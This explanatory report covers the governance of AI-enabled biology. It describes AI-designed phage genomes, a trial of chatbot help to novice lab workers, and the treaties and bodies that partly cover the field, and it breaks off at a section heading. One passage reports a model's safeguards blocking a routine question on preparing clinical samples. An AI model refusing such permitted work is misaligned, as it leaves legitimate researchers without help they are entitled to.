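# Why no international body is responsible for AI in biology, and how low participation by developing economies shapes its governance

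## What AI does in biology and how international bodies work

Biologists use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, write new stretches of DNA, plan experiments and work out why an experiment failed. The same abilities could help someone make a harmful organism. Knowledge and equipment that serve both peaceful and harmful ends are known as dual use, and they are common in biology. Because germs and computer files cross borders, much of the argument over rules is about international ones. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty, bans biological weapons. United Nations agencies deal with health and food, and a newer set of summits and panels deals with AI. The AI-biology intersection, meaning the use of AI systems to understand, design or make biological material, concerns all of them. Critics claim that no body is responsible for the whole, and that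 poorer countries have too small a part in the existing forums.

### Two kinds of model

A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as protein structures or genomes (an organism's complete genetic material), and predicts or designs biology. One example is ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that ESM3 generated a working green fluorescent protein, a glowing molecule that biologists use as a harmless marker inside cells. The new protein shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one, a gap equivalent to hundreds of millions of years of natural evolution.

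A general-purpose model, such as the large language model (LLM) behind a chatbot, learns mostly from text and handles questions in many fields, including biology. OpenAI's GPT-5 has also been used on green fluorescent protein, to lower the cost of making it. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 experiments, the cost fell to $422 a gram, compared with the previous best of $698. People chose the problem and set the limits, GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments, and the robots carried them out. It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5, because the team also improved its DNA template and cell extract in the round where performance jumped most.

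The distinction between the two kinds is becoming less clear. General-purpose models can now run specialised tools, and Chan and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests. But the two kinds still tend to have different makers, which matters for regulation. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can monitor what users ask and block some of it, but many biological models are files that anyone can download. An analysis cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced, of which 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The analysts classed some tools as potentially dangerous, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get.

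### From data to the laboratory

In August 2026 a group from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, reported that it had used AI to design complete genomes for new viruses. The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria but not people, animals or plants. The project included every step from data to living thing, and a different party controls each step.

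Scientists deposit genomes in shared databases, and the developer of a model chooses which of them to use. *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) describes a group that worked with two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which resemble language models but predict genetic sequences instead of text. The developers trained the models on the genomes of more than 2 million phages but deliberately left out viruses that infect people, according to Kovac in *AI just created a virus not found in nature*.

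The developer also decides who may have the finished model. Brian Hie, who led the work, offers Evo 2 free to anyone. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) reports his reasoning that open release speeds up research and that existing pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. The decision is hard to reverse because developers cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

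The user controls the design. The Stanford group started with a phage called ΦX174, whose genome has fewer than 6,000 letters (the human genome has 3 billion). The group generated thousands of candidates and used its own criteria to narrow them down to nearly 300.

Up to this point, everything is a computer file. To go further, the user needs physical DNA, which most laboratories order from a commercial supplier. The supplier sees both the sequence and the customer and can refuse the order, which is why Chan and colleagues call this a critical control point. Benchtop machines let users make DNA in their own laboratories without going through a supplier.

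The last step takes place in a laboratory, so responsibility for it falls to the university or company that runs the laboratory and to whoever funds the work. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the Stanford group built 285 of its designs and that 16 of them, about one in eighteen, produced viable phages. A mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one. This is the work's medical promise, because many infections no longer respond to antibiotics.

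Nobody controls the whole chain from AI model to user to DNA supplier. These can also be in three different countries, with the model coming from California, for example, and each government can inspect only what is within its own borders.

### How strong the evidence of danger is

The phage study alarmed some specialists in biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or unauthorised release of harmful organisms. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote in a commentary that AI can now compose viral genomes but "the governance to safely steer it does not" exist, as quoted in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. They fear that someone will train such models on viruses that infect people, animals or plants. Leaving those viruses out of the training data helps, but a user can put some of them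 back with further training. Inglesby and Hanke consider how easy that is, and how far it would go, an open question. Chan and colleagues report that researchers who tried it with Evo 2 obtained only a modest ability. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory. The phage study was also about as easy a case as one could pick, because experts were working with ΦX174, which is tiny, harmless and very well understood.

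The worry about general-purpose models is that a chatbot could substitute for the training an amateur lacks. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, though such questions don't test hands-on laboratory skill.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory on tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and 76 had the internet without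 AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that is not statistically significant.

This result does not prove that the models do not help. So few people succeeded that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result, as Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The team had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group was, however, ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 (a loss) to 2.62. The trial did not include obtaining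 materials or setting up a laboratory, which a real attempt would require.

The usual explanation for why the models helped so little is tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, point instead to the models' accuracy. Their analysis of the participants' transcripts, for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, and it describes the models of 2026 as more accurate. If they are right, part of the barrier was a product fault of the kind developers fix. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Both pieces come from SecureBio, which has a professional interest in these risks, and more accurate advice does not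 guarantee a successful experiment. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. The trial also admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so it cannot show what the models do for trained laboratory workers. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Half of the trial's participants came from biological fields, but the team found no clear sign that prior experience in biology changed the effect of AI on growing cells, the only core task with enough successes to check.

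Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and that AI does not make them more predictable or easier to use. The claim that they are easy to make seems at odds with a trial in which about 94% of participants failed at a simplified exercise, although results from undergraduates may not apply to a state with trained staff.

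According to the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, also describes these measures as precautionary.

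Precautions against the misuse of AI can also hinder legitimate researchers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, describes giving several models a routine question about preparing clinical samples. The safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked the question. All four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, answered it, and an expert colleague gave the best two 85%, against 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The evidence is anecdotal, with one question and one grader, but it illustrates the difficulty for any company that restricts its own model while others do not.

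### Treaties, secretariats and voluntary standards

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it, which are called state parties. As a rule it does not bind companies or scientists directly, so each state party has to pass and enforce its own laws, and some do this far better than others. Many treaties have a secretariat, a permanent staff that organises meetings, collects reports and carries out what the states have decided. The secretariat must act within its mandate, the task and powers that states have formally given it. Officials can interpret a mandate slightly more broadly, but they cannot give themselves the right to inspect laboratories when a new danger appears.

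Civil aviation is a convenient example of a complete system of international governance. In 1944, states signed the Chicago Convention, which set up the International Civil Aviation Organization. The organisation has a secretariat in Montreal and a council of states that adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that cannot meet a standard must notify the organisation of the difference.

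Disarmament talks often work by consensus instead, which means that nothing passes if any participating state formally objects. Consensus demands less than a unanimous vote because silence counts as assent, but it still gives every state a veto. This protects small countries from larger ones, though the larger ones can also use it to block agreements. Lewis concludes that every additional participant makes agreement harder, and that the United Nations is the wrong place to begin talks on AI. He thinks a few major powers, including China, should negotiate. That might well be quicker, but most of the world's governments would have no say in the text.

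A voluntary standard is an agreed way of doing something that nobody has to follow. The International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, publishes thousands of them, and companies comply because customers or insurers insist. A government can later write such a standard into law, but until then a company can ignore it without breaking any rule. Inglesby and Hanke object to voluntary safeguards for DNA orders for much the same reason, and Xinhua reports that they want the law to require screening of orders.

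### Which countries count as developing

Claims about low participation by developing economies depend on which countries count as developing. Advanced industrial economies are the high-income countries where companies and universities have built most of the capacity in AI and biotechnology. Developing economies are the low- and middle-income countries, which differ greatly in their capabilities and do not act as one bloc. Three groupings recur, and each divides countries differently.

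The World Bank classifies economies every July by national income per head. Its July 2025 list classed those above $13,935 as high income. Income per head is easy to compare across countries, but it is a poor measure of scientific strength and does not predict how a government will vote. The United Nations has five regional groups, used mainly to share out seats and chairmanships, and Japan and Bangladesh are both in the Asia-Pacific group. The Non-Aligned Movement is a political association of about 120 states that grew out of the refusal to join either side of the Cold War. It speaks for many developing countries in disarmament talks, but its members also include rich countries such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia.

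| Country | World Bank income group, July 2025 | UN regional group | Non-Aligned Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Upper-middle | Asia-Pacific | Observer |
| India | Lower-middle | Asia-Pacific | Member |
| Brazil | Upper-middle | Latin America and Caribbean | Observer |
| South Korea | High | Asia-Pacific | Outside |

China is the most awkward case. Its income was just below the high-income threshold in 2025 and it calls itself a developing country, yet the two open-weight models that did best in bede.im's comparison, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, come from Chinese companies. India has the lowest income of the four and a vaccine industry that supplies much of the world. Brazil, also middle-income, has large public institutes that make vaccines and is an observer of the Non-Aligned Movement, not a member. South Korea was poor within living memory, and the UN's trade and development body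 moved it into the group of developed countries only in 2021. It belongs to the Asia-Pacific group for UN elections but to the Western Group in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

Whether China is counted as a developing country can greatly change a figure for "developing-country participation". Under the World Bank's 2025 list, a meeting of the United States, the European Union and China includes a developing economy, even though no low-income country attends.

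## What it would mean to own the issue, and which bodies come close

*Governing the Unseen*, an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, makes the typical complaint that no United Nations body has a clear mandate to regulate AI, biology and security as a whole. Whether that is true depends on what a body must do to count as being in charge, which people who make this complaint rarely explain. A dozen organisations would qualify if it were enough to have held a meeting about AI and biology, but none controls every model and every laboratory in the world, and none is ever likely to.

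### Five tests

To own an issue, a body needs a mandate that covers all of it, and the membership, expertise, money and authority to act on it. Each of these requirements can be used to test how close a body comes to owning the issue.

The mandate must cover the use of AI in biology, and states must have granted it in writing, in a treaty, a constitution or a resolution. A health agency that may respond to any outbreak has a broad mandate in biology, but that mandate does not necessarily allow it to set conditions for releasing an AI model.

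Membership has to include at least the United States and China, whose companies and universities build most of the leading models, and the European countries and India, which have large biotechnology industries. Even Lewis, who wants few negotiators, expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want a place. There is also a case for including all other countries, because an outbreak could begin anywhere.

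Expertise means staff or permanent advisers who understand both machine learning and virology. Money means regular income from members, because an organisation funded by project grants tends to work on whatever its donors choose. Authority means the body can adopt decisions that members must follow or formally decline.

The International Civil Aviation Organization passes all of these tests in its own field. It has a council and safety standards, nearly every state belongs to it, and its members pay for a technical staff. Yet it can't ground an airline or fine a government. Owning an issue is therefore separate from having the power to inspect and punish.

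Discussing an issue, advising on it and funding work on it are all easier than owning it. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held two discussions alongside BWC talks in August 2026. UNIDIR (2026) describes a project presented there, RAND's Risk Index Observatory, which grades AI-enabled biological tools by how dangerous they are. The grades are advisory, so RAND can call a protein-design tool high-risk but can't make anyone withdraw it. A foundation that pays for such work can't order a withdrawal either. Much of the published work on AI and biology comes from organisations like these, which can make the issue seem to have more owners than it does.

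### The Biological Weapons Convention

In Article I of the BWC, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty doesn't list forbidden germs, so whether holding one is legal always depends on its purpose. A vaccine institute, for example, may keep anthrax that would be illegal in a weapons programme. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

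Because the ban depends on purpose, it still applies when the methods change. A government whose scientists use a model to design a virus for hostile use breaks Article I, just as it would if they had done the work by hand. Article I bans development as well as possession, so a state can break it long before it has a finished weapon. Modern Diplomacy is therefore only half right to argue that the treaty forbids results and leaves the means alone. It is less certain how early a state would be in breach, because the treaty doesn't define development, and a lawyer could argue over whether a design that exists only as a computer file is enough.

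Article I does not cover a developer who trains a biological model for medical research and posts it online, because the model's parameters are neither a germ nor a toxin and the developer's purpose is peaceful. Article IV has the same limit, since it requires each state party to prohibit and prevent, on its own territory, the things that Article I bans. A state may regulate biological models to carry out Article IV, but the treaty does not require it to, and a state that ignores them is not obviously in breach.

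The BWC has wider membership than almost any other candidate. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, counts 189 member countries. Members include the United States, China, Russia, India and every European Union country. Israel has not joined, and Egypt has signed but not ratified.

The treaty is weakest on expertise and money. It has no organisation of its own, only an Implementation Support Unit with about four staff inside the UN's disarmament office, and Prior notes that the treaty has no independent inspection body. States parties can make decisions by consensus at review conferences, held roughly every five years, where Article XII requires them to consider new science.

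A working group has been trying to fix some of this since 2022. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, the group has seven topics, including scientific developments, compliance and verification, and the treaty's institutions and finances. Its recommendations are due at the 2027 review conference, and after the August 2026 session it had five negotiating days left. Delegates had moved closer to agreement on a permanent science and technology mechanism, particularly on when and how often it would report, but they remained far apart on when a state may refuse to transfer biological materials and technology.

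Such a mechanism could easily cover AI. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that efforts to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks, and nothing in Article XII prevents this. The proposed design combines a body open to any state party with a small committee that writes the reports. But UNIDIR records that speakers at its August event agreed the mechanism should stay strictly advisory, so setting it up would give the BWC more expertise but no more authority.

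### Health, nature and chemicals

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the strongest legal powers of any candidate, though it has rarely used them. Its 1946 constitution makes it the directing and coordinating authority on international health work. Under Article 19, its members can adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote on any matter within its competence. Under Article 21, they can adopt regulations on a short list of subjects, including procedures to prevent the international spread of disease. These regulations bind every member that does not opt out in time. The International Health Regulations, the main rules on outbreaks, were adopted under that article. They define disease "irrespective of origin or source", so they would already cover an outbreak from an AI-designed virus.

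One could argue that the WHO could require checks on DNA orders because they are also procedures to prevent the spread of disease. Its members have never read Article 21 that way, and many would probably object. The WHO has issued only guidance on dual use research. UNIDIR describes an online tool, based on a 2022 WHO framework, in which a government or laboratory answers a set of questions and receives a risk score and a list of priorities. The WHO has also published guidance on the ethics of AI in health care, covering matters such as patient safety and bias.

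The difficulty is that the United States, until then the WHO's largest government donor, left in January 2026. The WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, though that is still far more than any other candidate has. If it took responsibility for AI in biology, its members would not include the country where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Arc Institute all work.

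The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on conserving nature and sharing the benefits of genetic resources, is the only one of these treaties under which an official process has taken up AI and biology together by name. Article 8(g) requires its parties, as far as possible, to control the risks that modified organisms pose to the environment, taking human health into account. A supplementary treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, adds rules on moving such organisms. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2012) explains that the protocol focuses on movement across borders and requires an importing country to give informed consent before receiving organisms intended for release into the environment.

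The parties have discussed synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things, for more than a decade. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) lists a first expert group in 2014, a second in 2019 and another set up at a conference in Cali in 2024. The Cali decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024), restated that parties should take a precautionary approach. Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours strict assessment, reported that parties in Cali disagreed on whether to keep up a regular search for new developments in the field.

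The newest expert group met in Montreal in May 2026. *CBD*, an account for Third World Network (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2026), reports that the group chose five priority areas, including AI and computational biology. In Nairobi that summer, governments argued about whether to have another group. The Convention on Biological Diversity has published the draft they sent to the October conference in Yerevan, which kept both options in square brackets, usually a sign of disagreement. The options were to create a new group, whose possible topics included AI and computational biology, or to state that a new group was "not necessary".

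Support for a new group did not follow national income. Sirinathsinghji and Lim list Egypt, South Africa, Tanzania, the European Union and Japan among the supporters. Argentina, Zimbabwe and Panama opposed one, and Panama called such groups a poor use of resources. Australia and New Zealand proposed in written statements to end the process.

Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports that the Yerevan conference took a decision on synthetic biology, but lists it among about 50 agenda items and doesn't give the outcome on AI. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a very long account of the conference, has no heading for synthetic biology, so it was probably not among the main events. The outcome has limited bearing on who owns the issue, because the proposed group would only have advised, by assessing AI's effects on synthetic biology and reporting back. The parties would still have made the decisions,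 and they work by consensus.

The convention also has gaps in money and membership. Carbon Brief reports a 27% fall in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030. A fund agreed in Cali to pay communities for the use of genetic resources was still nearly empty two years later. The United States signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it. Russia, Canada and Australia belong to the convention but not to the Cartagena Protocol.

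The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspectors, laboratories, a regular budget and several hundred staff, all of which the BWC lacks. UNIDIR describes the OPCW's scientific advisory board, whose 25 members serve as individuals and not as government representatives, as a model for the BWC's own mechanism. The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 states parties. Israel has signed but not ratified the convention, and Egypt and North Korea have not joined.

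In biology, however, its remit covers only toxins. Article II of the convention covers any chemical that harms through its effect on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. That includes poisonous proteins, and the treaty's strictest list includes two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Both weapons treaties would apply if someone used a biological model to design a new toxin as a weapon, but the OPCW would have no role if they designed a virus, because a virus harms by infecting and multiplying.

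### The Security Council's committee

The treaties mostly bind governments, but much of the worry about AI concerns individuals and small groups. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws against non-state actors making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. Members cannot opt out, because the Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind them all.

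The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology that could help someone design a biological weapon, provided that a treaty, an export-control arrangement or a national control list already covers it. A government could therefore bring certain biological models within the resolution by putting them on its own list, but it would not be breaking the resolution if it left them off.

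The committee that oversees this consists of the Council's fifteen members and has a small group of experts. It reviews governments' reports on the laws they have passed and matches requests for help with offers. It does not investigate laboratories or decide cases. The authority belongs to the Council, which can impose new duties if nine members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes them.

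### The forums for AI

All the bodies described above began with biology, chemistry or weapons. Those that began with AI have newer and weaker founding texts. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through Resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write a yearly report on the risks and benefits of AI. Under the resolution, the report should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and others, and the first is set for Geneva in July 2026.

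The panel and the dialogue could both discuss AI in biology, but the resolution confines them to the non-military domain. A state's biological weapons programme is therefore outside their remit, while an accident or a crime by a private actor arguably falls within it. Neither body can adopt rules. Every UN member can attend the dialogue, including the United States, although it voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. UNESCO has a recommendation on the ethics of AI, but Modern Diplomacy points out that it covers transparency, fairness and human control and has little bearing on biosecurity.

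The network of government AI institutes has deeper technical knowledge. Its founding members adopted a mission statement in San Francisco in November 2024, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes test advanced models, and the British and American ones have examined whether those models help with dangerous biology, so the network is one of the few places where government staff know both AI and biology. The founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China or India. The mission statement creates no legal duties. If an institute finds a dangerous model, any action depends on its own government or the company's goodwill.

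### Two bodies without states

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, works on only one step of the chain, DNA synthesis screening, in which suppliers check DNA orders and customers for signs of danger. UNIDIR reports that IBBIS's free software, the Common Mechanism, and its map of national rules help suppliers screen orders across more than fifty regulatory frameworks.

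The AIxBio Global Forum covers the broadest subject. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* gives the forum's purpose as reducing biosecurity risks where AI meets the life sciences, which is very nearly the mandate that no international body holds. Its more than 25 members include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, Tianjin University in China, the Indian Institute of Science and Redeemer's University in Nigeria. It has one working group on biological design tools and another on assessing risks, and it publishes statements and recommendations.

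This membership is better than that of the AI institutes in one respect, since it includes people from China and India. But they take part as individuals, and no government has given the forum its task. Lewis would not let such participants sit as equals with states in any negotiation, because he fears it would turn into a seminar. That worry is reasonable for a treaty negotiation but less persuasive as an argument against non-state bodies in general. A supplier can use the IBBIS software on an order today, and no treaty body offers anything as practical for that step.

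| Body | Mandate in this area | Major states outside | Expertise | Money | Authority to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Biological weapons, judged by purpose | Israel; Egypt has not ratified | Very small staff; science mechanism under negotiation | Very little | States parties, by consensus |
| WHO | Human disease from any source | United States | Strong in health, limited in AI | Large but shrinking | Members can adopt binding rules on some subjects |
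| Convention on Biological Diversity | Modified organisms and nature | United States | Temporary expert groups | Short of funds | Parties, by consensus |
| OPCW | Toxins, but not living agents | Israel, Egypt, North Korea | Strong in chemistry | Regular budget | Member states, within the chemical treaty |
| 1540 committee | Weapons in private hands | None; the duties bind all UN members | Small expert group | Modest | None of its own; the Council decides |
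| UN AI panel and dialogue | AI outside the military | None formally; the United States opposed the panel | Strong in AI | Modest | None |
| Network of AI institutes | Testing of advanced AI | China, India, Russia | Strong in AI, some biology | Each government pays for its own | None |
| IBBIS | DNA orders | Not an organisation of states | Strong in screening | Donors | None |
| AIxBio Global Forum | AI and biology together | Not an organisation of states | Strong in both | Donors | None |

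No body in the table passes every test. The bodies with the most relevant knowledge of AI have no authority, and those with authority have mandates that focus on weapons, disease or nature. The only body whose purpose matches the intersection of AI and biology is a private forum.

### A case in four countries

In a hypothetical case, a university in country A posts a biological model online for anyone to download. A group in country B trains it further on data on viruses that infect people, which the developers had left out, and uses it to design a new sequence. The group orders the DNA from a company in country C and builds the virus. Months later, an outbreak begins in country D.

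At the first step, in A, no international body has the authority to act. The university has a peaceful purpose, so it has not broken the rule in Article I, and it has made no organism, so the Cartagena Protocol does not apply. The UN panel can still describe open models in its yearly report, BWC states can discuss them, and the AIxBio Global Forum can recommend that developers test a model before release. If A has an AI institute, the institute can offer to run the test. But only A's government can require a test or delay the release, and only if its law allows that.

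How the law treats the second step, in B, depends on the group's intent. If the group works for the government of B and wants a weapon, B has broken the BWC. If it is a private group with the same aim, the BWC and Resolution 1540 both require B to have laws against its work. The 1540 committee can ask B whether those laws exist, but it can't inspect the laboratory. If the group is trying to develop a vaccine, neither the BWC's ban nor the resolution applies, and no international body has the authority to decide whether the extra training was a good idea. All three groups might run the same software on the same data, so nobody outside could tell which kind of group it was, perhaps for months.

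In C, the decisive party is the company supplying the DNA, which can screen the order with the IBBIS software and refuse to fill it. The government of C can make screening compulsory. Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS* lists a report in the journal *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA. C decides for itself whether to have such rules, and no international official may check the supplier's records. Resolution 1540 requires export controls on related materials, and the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, agrees lists of dangerous agents and genetic elements. However, China and Russia do not belong to the group, and a sequence newly designed by a model may not match anything on a list. The Cartagena Protocol is also little help because it covers living organisms, including viruses, but not separate pieces of DNA in a tube.

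Once the outbreak begins in D, several bodies have a role. The International Health Regulations give D 48 hours to assess the event and, if it could be an international emergency, another 24 to notify the WHO. The WHO can share information with other countries, declare an emergency and, if D agrees, send help. If the virus had escaped by accident from the laboratory in B, and B belonged to the Cartagena Protocol, B might have to warn its neighbours under Article 17, though that article is mainly about harm to nature. If D suspected an attack, it could take the matter to the Security Council or ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. If the virus had infected cattle instead of people, the World Organisation for Animal Health would take the WHO's place.

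All of these bodies get involved late, and none can easily trace what happened. Suppose the WHO's scientists suspected that the virus was artificial. They could ask B and C for access, but either could refuse. Asking A would help even less, because a university that posts a file for anyone to download does not usually know who downloaded it or what they did with it.

Which countries are involved also matters. If A is the United States, the model comes from a country outside both the WHO and the Convention on Biological Diversity. If C is China, the supplier is in a country outside the network of AI institutes and the Australia Group. If A were France, B Japan, C the United Kingdom and D Kenya, all four would belong to the BWC, the WHO and the Convention on Biological Diversity, but even then no international body could have stopped the university from posting the model.

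### Nobody, or several in part

No international body owns the issue in the strict sense. None of the nine candidates passes all five tests, and a small reform would not be enough for any of them to do so. The BWC would need a staff and a mandate that covered AI models. The WHO would need the United States to rejoin, and its members would have to be willing to interpret its constitution more broadly than they ever have.

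No UN body has a standing responsibility for AI in biology, although some have the power to take up the whole issue. The General Assembly may discuss almost any subject. The Security Council may act on anything it considers a threat to international peace, as it did when it applied that description to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014. In principle, it could order every state to regulate biological AI models, much as it ordered them in 2004 to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. But nobody on the Council has the job of following these models from year to year, and any permanent member could veto a resolution about them.

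The claim is more misleading when it suggests that AI-enabled biology is beyond all control, as Modern Diplomacy does in placing the field in a "regulatory shadow". A state that uses AI to make a biological weapon breaks a treaty with 189 members. A private group that does so should be breaking the law of whichever country it is in, since Resolution 1540 requires every country to prohibit it. The WHO has a clear role in any resulting outbreak, whatever its cause. It is therefore more accurate to say that several bodies each own part of the issue.

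The parts of the issue that international bodies own do not add up to a whole. In the four-country case, they overlap in D, where health officials and weapons investigators might both want the same samples for different reasons. In C, the only international help is a list, a resolution about national laws and a piece of free software. No international body has a part in A, or in B while the group's purpose is peaceful or unknown. This leaves no international owner for the release and adaptation of biological models, which happen between the collection of training data and the first order for DNA.

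## Why no body has been given the job

States could have closed this gap by expanding an existing treaty or writing a new one. There are five common explanations for why they haven't, and the choice between them matters for reform because donors can help with a shortage of money, but more money will change little if powerful states don't want an international body in this field.

### Five explanations

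One explanation is that governments divided their treaties by weapon and by sector decades before AI mattered. Separate treaties cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and biodiversity, so AI in biology, which involves all three, does not clearly belong under any of them.

Another reason is that treaties bind states, while companies and universities hold the capability, often in files that cross borders. *Rethinking science diplomacy and global biosecurity* (Namdeo and Zhang, 2024) makes a similar argument about biology in general, that much advanced work now happens outside conventional scientific institutions and therefore outside the rules written for them. Falling costs are part of the reason. Sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022.

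Some people blame the consensus rule, and others blame conflicting interests. States with strong biotechnology industries fear that inspectors would expose trade secrets and defence research, while states without such industries fear that tighter rules would become a reason to refuse them technology, so both may prefer to have no responsible body. A third explanation is that the Biological Weapons Convention's review conferences meet only every five years or so and its secretariat is tiny.

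All of these explanations are plausible. The best test of them is the inspection system that states tried to create for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), their closest attempt at such a body.

### The inspection protocol

The BWC has no verification procedures, which would check whether states comply with it. After revelations about secret weapons programmes in Iraq and the Soviet Union, its members agreed in 1994 to negotiate a binding addition, called a protocol. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the terms of that decision doomed the talks, because members could reach consensus only by including everyone's aims. Western states wanted measures to check compliance, and Russia wanted definitions of words in the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted action on Article X, under which states exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology.

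In March 2001, after six years of talks, the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text. Tucker lists its main elements in *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)*. States would declare the facilities most easily turned to weapons work. Inspectors would visit some of them at random, follow up doubtful declarations and investigate alleged violations. The text also provided for a new organisation to run the system. If that organisation existed today, it would probably be the obvious candidate to deal with AI in biology.

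By 25 July 2001, about 50 of the roughly 55 states negotiating the Biological Weapons Protocol had accepted the text as a basis for finishing the talks. That day the United States rejected it and said no changes would make it acceptable. The American negotiator explained why in a speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001).

His main argument was that the negotiators had modelled the protocol on the chemical treaty, which does not suit biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them need recognisable equipment. For economic reasons there are few such plants, so inspectors can list them all and visit each one regularly. In biology, almost any facility of some size could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, possibly tens of thousands, and they changed often. States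 would therefore declare a nearly random selection of facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat.

Mahley also argued that the visits would do harm, because an inspector could work out a company's market from the capacity of its plant, or its methods from the layout of the equipment. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks and so the most secrets at risk. He also objected to other delegations' demands to abolish the Australia Group of exporting countries, saying that the BWC was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty".

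### What the others replied

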